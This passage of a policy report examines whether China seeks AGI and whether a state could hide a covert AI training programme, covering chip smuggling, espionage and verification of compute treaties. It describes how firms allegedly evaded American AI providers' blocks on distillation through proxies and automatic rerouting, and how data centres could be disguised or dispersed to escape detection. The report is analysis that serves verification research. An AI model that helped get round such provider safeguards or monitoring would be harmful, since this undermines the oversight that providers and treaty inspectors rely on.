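The phrase in the Five-Year Plan is also ambiguous and could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. If it means AGI, China's leaders have for the first time told the whole government to look for routes to human-level machines, and the first premise of the American argument has official support. If it means general-purpose AI, they have asked for more versatile software. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses to the plan, read it as general-purpose AI and held that the phrase was the closest the document comes to AGI.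 Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan contains the same six characters, so whether this is the first reference depends on how they are translated.

Here AGI is the better reading. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points to the next sentence, in which the drafters promise to develop "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries. The drafters had a separate term for general-purpose systems and treated them as something that already exists, so it would be odd if they had, one sentence earlier, asked researchers to explore paths to the same thing. Xinhua, the state news agency, also used "artificial general intelligence" for foreign readers. In 2017 and 2023 there was less context,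 and the more modest translation is at least as likely.

This gives the American argument little support, because the verb is "explore". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, notes that the wording implies neither a near date for AGI nor confidence in any one method. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

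### The case that deployment comes first

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an article written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether China's leaders expect AI to surpass people at essentially all mental work within years, and are investing accordingly. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. There was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and China had no central project to build it. Funding also supported the Skeptic's case.

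The "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. In 2023 the industry ministry made AGI a funding theme alongside the metaverse, and the data centres it had in mind would hold just 1,024 processors each. The largest sum is the trillion yuan ($140 billion) that the Bank of China promised in January 2025. Over five years that comes to $28 billion a year, which has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft as well as AI. Stargate, the data centre venture led by OpenAI, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone.

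The comparison is a little unfair, since Stargate is private and the US government has no project to build AGI either. But the figures do show that China's government had not made up for its companies' smaller budgets, as it might well have done if it had thought AGI was close.

Other observers came to similar conclusions. The Wire China, which has published people on both sides of the debate, ran *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* in September 2025. In it, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that it was unclear whether the leaders even wanted it, but that they did want the economy to grow without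 relying on cheap exports. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) described Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, with only a few talking about AGI as a turning point in history.

Jamestown counters that deployment and frontier research are two parts of one strategy, so evidence of the first is not evidence against the second. Wide use of AI brings in revenue and data, which help developers build better models. This is a fair point, so counting how often officials mention factories will not settle whether the state aims at AGI. Better evidence comes from cases where speed towards the frontier conflicted with something else Beijing wanted.

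At least two cases suggest that the Chinese state has put other goals ahead of developing AI as fast as possible. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, but waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the public. The stronger evidence is that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect China's own chipmakers after Washington relaxed its controls on the chip, according to Brookings. Large imports would have added computing power that China's own factories could not match for years. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the winner would take everything, would surely have bought every chip it could get. Beijing may have feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, but that is a long-term worry, which suggests that Chinese leaders expect a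 long contest.

The weak point in the deployment case is that China has been short of chips throughout. A country that can't build the largest computing clusters will naturally emphasize efficiency and robots, and might talk differently if it had the hardware. ChinaTalk's Believer made this argument. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small and often underused sites. That suggests China lacked conviction as well as chips. But the chips had many owners, and only a very rich company or a determined state could have brought them together.

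### What the companies want

Chinese founders talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that "our destination is AGI", and that the company is betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that combine text with images and other inputs. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has described research on superintelligence and how to control it, with the aim of leading the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, regards AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He has also made a commercial case, arguing that wages make up about half of world output, so a machine that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry on earth.

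Other Chinese technology companies are less enthusiastic about AGI. Tencent and ByteDance have invested in "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will respond to an action. ByteDance regards these models as one path to AGI. Robin Li of Baidu has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, thinks China should apply AI to practical problems and leave AGI to the Americans. His view matters because Huawei designs the chips that any Chinese AGI effort would need.

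Some of the enthusiasm is marketing. Z.ai's chief executive set out his vision of AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as all about bubbles. The companies may also be aiming for something less ambitious than American readers imagine. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, says Chinese laboratories understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". Wu has put the threshold at 80% of human abilities.

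Jamestown cites Wu's remarks as a sign that "the Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But Wu runs a company with shareholders, and if his opinions were evidence of state policy, Ren's would be too. State spending is better evidence of how the companies and the state are connected. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale argued that Beijing makes some choices cheaper than others rather than directing firms to build particular models. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese chips. Z.ai adapted its models to Huawei's chips partly because public contracts in effect require it. These incentives reward self-reliance, and a company gets no more from them for being closer to AGI.

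Officials also take ideas from scientists. Qian traced the technologies listed in the Five-Year Plan to talks that leading researchers had given on AGI in 2024 and 2025. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, expects AGI not only to process data but also to sense its surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens, among people as well as objects. Many of his colleagues share this view, and they expect AGI to be developed through robotics and to take a long time. If Chinese leaders come to believe in AGI, they may first believe in this version, which suits a country with many factories and too few chips.

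### What the models of 2026 changed

It is no longer plausible that China lacks companies able to make a serious attempt at AGI. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released models that trail the best American ones by months. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that investors had no faith in Chinese AI because none of the major start-ups with outside backers was worth more than $3.3 billion, but by July 2026 investors valued Z.ai alone at about twenty times that.

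Their success makes the state's beliefs matter less, though it is still no evidence of a state plan. Companies are automating their own research because it saves money, whatever they or their government think about AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has built a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American laboratories would call this an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Neither Chinese developer used the phrase, and the Shanghai team presented its work as a contribution to the "AI+" targets. A search of Chinese documents for the word "AGI" will miss work like this and return much unrelated material.

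ChinaTalk named two signs that would change its verdict: leaders talking differently about AGI, and the state or big investors pooling scattered resources. There are now faint signs of both. China's leaders included half a sentence on AGI in a five-year plan. In the same plan, they told officials to study whether to build "ultra-large" computing clusters. The state also now owns part of DeepSeek, and the company's other investors expect the state to guarantee its future. If Beijing decided to build those clusters and reserve them for one or two developers, that would be the clearest sign yet that it had moved from exploring AGI to pursuing it.

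## Is there evidence of a secret Chinese programme?

Nobody has published direct evidence of a covert Chinese AGI programme. The most specific suggestion concerns a military building site in Beijing, but the analyst who made it found no sign of large-scale computing there. There is much better evidence that Chinese companies conceal how they obtain American chips and copy American models, though hiding a purchase from US customs is very different from hiding a state programme.

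### Beijing Military City

The Chinese armed forces are building a guarded complex in south-west Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. The Financial Times reported signs of construction underground, where satellites cannot see. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, accepts that the complex is probably a hardened command centre, but suggests that it could also hide a data centre for training AGI. He was giving a personal opinion.

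The argument is mostly that the site would be suitable. A command centre needs heavy security anyway, so the guards would not arouse suspicion. The site has room to expand, including over a neighbouring golf course, and nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. Webster adds that training a large model requires hundreds of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Spreading them across distant sites would slow this exchange, so a developer would want one enormous campus.

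At most, this shows that the site could hold a data centre. Webster's comparison of scale is also wrong. He compares the site's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but 92 acres (about four million square feet) is the floor area of Meta's buildings. The campus covers more than 2,000 acres, so Meta has the larger site. A single campus is important but not essential, since Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

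The larger problem is that everything observed at the site fits a command centre, which would be big, guarded and partly underground whether or not it contained AI chips. Webster himself writes, after what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, that "there is no public evidence" of large AI computing facilities there. He adds that if the Chinese Communist Party were committed to a covert programme, it would of course try to conceal any evidence.

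A well-hidden programme might leave no visible evidence, but the lack of evidence can't count as evidence that the programme exists. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. People who look for a data centre under Beijing Military City will find nothing if there isn't one, and will also find nothing if there is one and the concealment has worked. An empty search therefore counts slightly against the theory, unless the concealment is perfect, in which case it makes no difference. Concealment can explain why evidence is missing, but there has to be some other reason to believe in the programme. Otherwise an analyst in Beijing could use the same argument to claim that any large American base hides a secret programme.

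Webster's search was brief, so its failure is also weak evidence. Better evidence would be something that a data centre needs and a command centre doesn't, such as a power supply for hundreds of thousands of chips, or a record of the chips being delivered.

### What American agencies have said

If anyone outside China knew of a covert programme, it would probably be the US intelligence agencies. Their unclassified statements describe China as a strong competitor that works largely in the open.

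In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It credited China's progress to a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The assessment's discussion of AI and its overview of Chinese strategy mention neither AGI nor a secret programme. The previous year's edition similarly said that Beijing had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

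According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), Pentagon officials wrote in their December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military that China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" had narrowed the gap with leading American models during 2024. They described the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as using military-civil fusion to draw on that work. In this account, the best Chinese AI starts in companies and universities, and the armed forces get it from them. One would expect the reverse if the state had a secret laboratory well ahead of DeepSeek.

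These documents are unclassified, and the agencies may know more than they publish. But they publish suspicions about other hidden programmes. The same 2026 assessment states that China "probably possesses" chemical and biological weapons capabilities, and that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The Trump administration has also publicly accused Chinese AI companies. It would have strong reasons to reveal a secret AGI programme if it had found one, though it might keep quiet to protect a spy or its access to intercepted communications. The silence is modest evidence that the agencies have not found a programme, and weaker evidence that there isn't one.

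On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun sharing top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI with American developers. One current and two former officials described the arrangement (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). A new CIA unit briefs the companies on Beijing's AI strategy, where Chinese work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment.

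Before these briefings, the CIA had for decades avoided passing foreign companies' secrets to American ones, partly for fear of distorting the market at home, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). Under an order President Biden signed in 2022, giving American companies a competitive advantage is not a legitimate reason to collect foreign trade secrets. The CIA would not explain how the new unit fits with that order. The briefings do have a precedent in the Cold War, when the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors.

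Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said Beijing was "gravely concerned". She accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing other countries' trade secrets. Washington accuses Beijing of much the same.

The report shows that the CIA is watching Chinese AI closely. No published description of the briefings mentions a covert programme, though nobody outside has seen the briefings themselves. The briefings also make the public argument harder to judge. If executives have access to classified intelligence, their warnings about China may rest on it or only on public information, and outsiders cannot tell which.

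### What the armed forces write and buy

Chinese officers discuss AGI in print. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, two months after the US-China Commission called for an American Manhattan Project for AGI. The article is evidence that the Chinese military takes the idea seriously enough to publish it, but not that the military is building AGI. It would be more suspicious if officers who had written about AGI for years suddenly stopped.

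Most Chinese military writing on AI is about what officers call "intelligentised" warfare. They expect AI to change war as deeply as mechanisation did, by spreading through reconnaissance, weapons and command. This would require many useful systems but would not depend on a single machine that outthinks everyone.

In public tenders and contracts, China's armed forces have sought software to control drones and other unmanned vehicles, sort through surveillance data, suggest options to commanders, and make deepfake images and videos for disinformation. In 2024, the Pentagon listed nearly the same purposes for China's military AI investment, plus cyber operations. Useful versions of all these tools don't require AGI, and the military could buy them from existing companies without training a frontier model.

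Procurement records are limited evidence because the armed forces don't publish their most sensitive contracts. They are better evidence of what ordinary military researchers have to work with, as are those researchers' scientific papers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. They would have had less need to do so if they had access to a better Chinese model. A government could keep such a model from most of its own researchers, but it would then give up much of the military benefit for as long as the secret lasted.

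Military links to data centres are also easy to find. A research institute linked to the Chinese government counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Strider and SCSP identified 856 organisations involved in the construction, of which at least 88 (about one in ten) had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. The last category is broad, since Washington has sanctioned many Chinese technology firms that sell mainly to civilians. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has some interest in finding threats.

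Strider and SCSP put the projected capacity at over 750 exaflops, well above official targets. That is equivalent to some 750,000 H100s, or more than nine times what Huawei has at Horinger. But much of this capacity was still only planned. The investigators also found it in open sources, so the owners weren't hiding it, and the data centres are spread across every region of the country. A large state programme could use this capacity, but somebody would first have to bring a good part of it together.

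### Smuggling, espionage and distillation

Chinese organisations hide some of their AI work, and chips are the clearest case. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. Other allegations involve larger businesses. TechSpot reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied knowing of plans to smuggle AI chips into China and denied sharing company secrets with the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing firm.

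The total is very uncertain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have provided more computing power than Horinger does now. Smuggling leaves more room for a secret programme than any other known hidden activity, because nobody can say where all the chips went. But a programme would need to get tens of thousands of them into one network, and smugglers sell to whoever pays, which could scatter the chips among many buyers.

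There is also good evidence of espionage. The American agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US government and private networks. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. Harris and Harris allege much wider penetration of American laboratories. They may be right, since the secrets are valuable and many people have access to them, but there is far less public evidence for that claim than there is in the Google case.

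The accusation Washington has pressed hardest concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and, where it is visible, the reasoning behind them. Developers everywhere distil their own models, but American companies' terms of use restrict distilling their models to build a competitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic made accusations of this kind early in 2026 against Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

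The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave the fullest account in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the results to train its V3 and R1 models, and Alibaba used them to improve its Qwen models.

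The agencies said the companies use elaborate methods to conceal their activity. The companies send requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. If an American company blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. They also check the answers for tampering by the American company.

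The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The volume of distilled data alone doesn't establish this. DeepSeek trained V3 on almost 15 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But volume is a poor measure of value, because developers use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of excellent material can greatly improve a model's reasoning. The companies plainly gained something from distillation, but it is hard to say from outside how much of their progress came from it.

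### A covert programme, or companies catching up?

These activities mostly look like companies catching up, and the companies have ordinary reasons to hide them. It is illegal to export the best chips to China without a licence, so buyers use front companies. American developers close the accounts of Chinese rivals that copy their models, so the rivals use proxies. These companies are hiding from the US government and their suppliers, and would do so even if Beijing had no interest in AGI.

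DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their strongest models for anyone to download, which a covert programme would be very unlikely to do. Their use of distillation also suggests that they are behind, because a developer gains little from copying a model it has already overtaken. Kratsios argued that models built this way may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

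The strongest official hint of state involvement is the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" in the September advisory. Awareness is much weaker than direction, since a government can knowingly let its companies copy foreign products, which helps its economy, without ordering them to. The agencies had every reason to allege that Beijing had ordered the campaigns if they could support it, but in the advisory's summary they alleged only that it was likely aware of them.

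A secret laboratory could use these channels to buy smuggled chips, receive stolen algorithms and learn from American models instead of building everything from scratch, which makes a covert programme more feasible. But the channels would exist even without such a programme, and the recipients that investigators have named are mostly companies that operate openly and have customers.

The shortage of chips is harder to interpret. Asia Society found at the Shanghai conference in July that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips, and that their engineers spend valuable time adapting models to domestic ones. Export controls, weak Chinese production and rising demand are enough to explain the shortage, though a secret programme taking the best hardware would also produce one. Beijing also limits imports of Nvidia's H200, which it would be unlikely to do if a hidden programme badly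 needed chips. If such a programme exists, it is more likely to be a modest research effort than a project about to overtake the publicly known companies.

### Russia and other rivals

The argument about secret programmes applies to other states in principle, but it is weak for most of them because they have too little computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all countries other than the United States and China together have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. Russia has only part of that, alongside Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, and sanctions restrict its access to chips. The 2026 US threat assessment names no rival except China in its section on AI. North Korea steals at least $1 billion a year through cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes, enough to buy about 33,000 H100s if it spent all the money on chips and could find a seller. These states are more likely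 to get a powerful model by stealing it than by training it, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and both Russia and North Korea have capable hackers. Better security at the laboratories would reduce that risk, but an American race to build AGI first would create a more powerful model for them to steal.

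## Could a state hide a programme large enough to matter?

A state could hide a few thousand AI chips fairly easily and might hide 100,000 with careful planning, but it would have very little chance of hiding a new site as big as the largest American ones. How much this limits a secret programme depends on its aim. Overtaking the leading companies takes an enormous number of chips, but repeating what they did a year or two ago can take surprisingly few.

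### What a programme needs

A project with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts around the clock, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates about 130 megawatts for the same number of chips, based on Nvidia's rating for its servers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that servers run at about 80% of their rating and that cooling adds 60%, which works out at 160 megawatts. Nvidia's newest chips need roughly half as much power for the same work. Huawei's do less work per watt, so a project using Chinese chips would need more power.

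A load of 140 megawatts equals the average electricity use of about 117,000 American homes. This is tiny for China as a whole, which added nearly 3,000 times as much generating capacity in 2024 alone, but it is large for a single site. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States average 150 megawatts or more, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chipmaking. China has much more heavy industry, so it has more places where such a load would look normal.

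The imaginary project would be medium-sized by the standards of AI companies. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska that has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, needs 237 megawatts for the computers alone and cost $9 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has nearly twelve times the imaginary project's computing power, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about four-fifths of it. Judging by the costs of Omaha and Horinger, 100,000 chips and their buildings would cost between $5 billion and $8 billion.

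The project could train a respectable model. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so 100,000 of them would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. They would need about five months to match the computing Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, and little more than a day to match Kimi K2 Thinking. With 1,000 chips, the Kimi training run would take about four months and draw as much power as a large hospital.

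A state could hide a training run like Kimi's in an ordinary building, but it would gain little, because Moonshot gives that model away. Developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments, in addition to the final run. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would need much better methods than everyone else to get ahead.

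### What outsiders can see

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre drawing 140 megawatts has to get rid of about 140 megawatts of heat. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 5,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. This is why Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment when it searches satellite images for data centres. It combines the images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate how much computing power each site holds.

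Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the equipment that different sizes of data centre require:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Far too much cooling for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
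| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. They acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

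The simplest way to disguise a data centre is to put it in a building that already has heavy power lines and gives off a lot of heat, such as a steelworks. Infrared cameras can detect a data centre's heat, but a steelworks would be hot anyway. Building underground hides the structure, though the heat still has to escape somewhere. Scher and Thiergart note that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other facilities, which is the difficulty with Beijing Military City.

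**Electricity.** Records from the power grid could narrow the search. Parshall assumes that a hidden data centre would need a host facility using at least five times as much power, because a smaller host's bills would reveal it. A 140-megawatt project would need a host that uses 700 megawatts, and only the very largest smelters and industrial complexes use that much. Grid operators have found far smaller loads. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as 16 AI chips with their cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down each line with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

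But BC Hydro was searching its own grid. American analysts don't have China's meter readings, and a Chinese utility would be very unlikely to report a project its government was hiding. The state could also power the project without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for the whole project.

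**Chips.** Few companies make advanced chips, so researchers can trace most of the chips from factory to buyer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest but would still miss about a million chips, ten times as many as the imaginary project needs.

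The middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. A buyer willing to pay could have acquired some of them. The state could more easily take chips from Huawei. A project of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 11% of Huawei's 2026 output, and no foreign company would have a record of the sale. Chip records therefore set only a high upper limit on the size of a secret Chinese programme.

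Anyone who helps build or supply a secret data centre could talk about it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will take a few thousand workers about two years to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), a study led by the research organisation RAND, suggests checking news reports, social media posts and the paperwork of companies that sell specialised data centre parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also lists local residents as possible informants.

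A project also needs researchers, and the good ones are well known to their foreign colleagues. If several dozen of them stopped publishing and left their jobs at about the same time, somebody would probably notice. The state could avoid this by leaving them in their jobs and giving them secret work part-time. To discover this, an outsider would have to recruit one of them, intercept their messages or break into their computers. These are also the best ways to learn what a project is for, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't distinguish a machine training an AGI system from one predicting the weather.

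### How likely is detection, and how soon?

The best-known estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and inspect each other's data centres. The group estimated how many chips China could divert if it began preparing a year before the deal. The result, as quoted in a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, was between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence, "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

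*Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to the others. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because everybody else would have so much more computing power.

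But even a small share of the world's chips could be a large number. The scenario supposes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and the group's middle estimate for a hidden project was 1.5 million, which is under 1% of the total but more than Colossus 2 has today. That small share is fairly reassuring if a secret project is dangerous only when it gets ahead of everyone else, but much less so if AGI is dangerous once anyone builds it and 1.5 million chips are enough to do so.

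These estimates also assume access that the United States doesn't have. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Epoch AI's public catalogue of such sites, which deliberately concentrates on the biggest, covers only 15% of the world's chips. Spy agencies surely know of more sites, but governments and companies would still have to disclose much of the remainder, and without an agreement Beijing has no reason to do so. The chance of finding a hidden Chinese project today is lower than the Plan A figures, though nobody has published a careful estimate of how much lower.

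Parshall comes closest to an answer on timing, with a target of finding a hidden project within two years. This is the longest that a training run is worth continuing under the sort of treaty Parshall considers. Beyond that point, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. If hardware, methods and spending improve at yearly rates *g*, the longest worthwhile run is

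T = 1 / (g_hardware + g_methods + g_spending)

A treaty would slow all of these down. With improvements of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the rates (as natural logarithms) add up to about 0.49, and T is about two years. At present, hardware improves by about 37% a year and methods roughly threefold, and those two alone bring T below nine months. A two-year search may therefore be quick enough under a treaty but much too slow without one, unless it finds the project during construction.

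### What an agreement would add

Most research on finding hidden AI projects asks how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty. The study with the broadest aims is by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes three goals: locating chips, checking that they are not training large models, and confirming safety test results. Scher and Thiergart think governments could be using whistleblowers, interviews and other human sources within a year, sooner than most of the technology would be ready.

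Baker and colleagues want the checks to overlap, so that a cheat who evades one still has to evade the others. Some would rely on security features built into the chips or on devices attached to them, and others on interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for hidden rooms in declared data centres. The team warns that spreading training over many small sites would make undeclared computing harder to find.

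*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. It still concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install simple monitoring hardware in each other's data centres and build one more that both sides inspect and trust. That centre could check the records from the others without revealing anyone's models or data. Rules for AI in drones and other weapons would be much harder to agree on, because armies don't want foreigners inspecting their weapons.

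Monitoring a known data centre is easier than finding a hidden one. Training and everyday use produce different patterns of power consumption, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that catches most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise tested still went undetected after a day about one time in seven. But it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, so anyone using it would lose nearly half of the data centre's output.

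These methods do not find undeclared buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under supervision. They think finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

### Ways around detection

**Better methods** make every project easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a job for 100,000 chips becomes one for about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. The project would then be too small for satellites to find reliably. The same progress also helps the leaders, so a hidden project doesn't necessarily catch up with them. But over time, smaller and less visible groups become able to build systems of any given level of danger. This matters more for treaties than for the present race, because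 a treaty that works at first may become impossible to check later.

**Spreading out** helps for a similar reason. Most projects stay in one place because training requires a constant exchange of data. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites exchange improvements only occasionally. Parshall found that this adds little to the total computing required, unless there are very many sites with little memory and slow connections. On generous assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ calculations, twice what went into Grok 4, would take about 20,000 H100s two years. Ten sites could each hold 2,000 of those chips and draw just over 3 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably spot.

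But more sites also mean more staff and more chances to be caught. Suppose inspectors visit 3% of all the buildings that could hold a secret site, chosen at random. They will probably miss a project that uses only one building, but if it uses 100, the chance that they miss every one is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Parshall applied this kind of reasoning to the United States and found that, in many cases, inspectors would need around 30,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one site. American workplace safety inspectors already make about that many, so a government could feasibly do this in its own territory. But no foreign power could make 30,000 surprise visits in China without Beijing's consent.

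*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a more exotic hiding place, the seabed, where cold water would carry off a data centre's heat and satellites usually wouldn't detect it. The main obstacle is maintenance, because parts fail constantly during a large training run and technicians can't easily replace them underwater. Such a project would be easiest to catch during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables.

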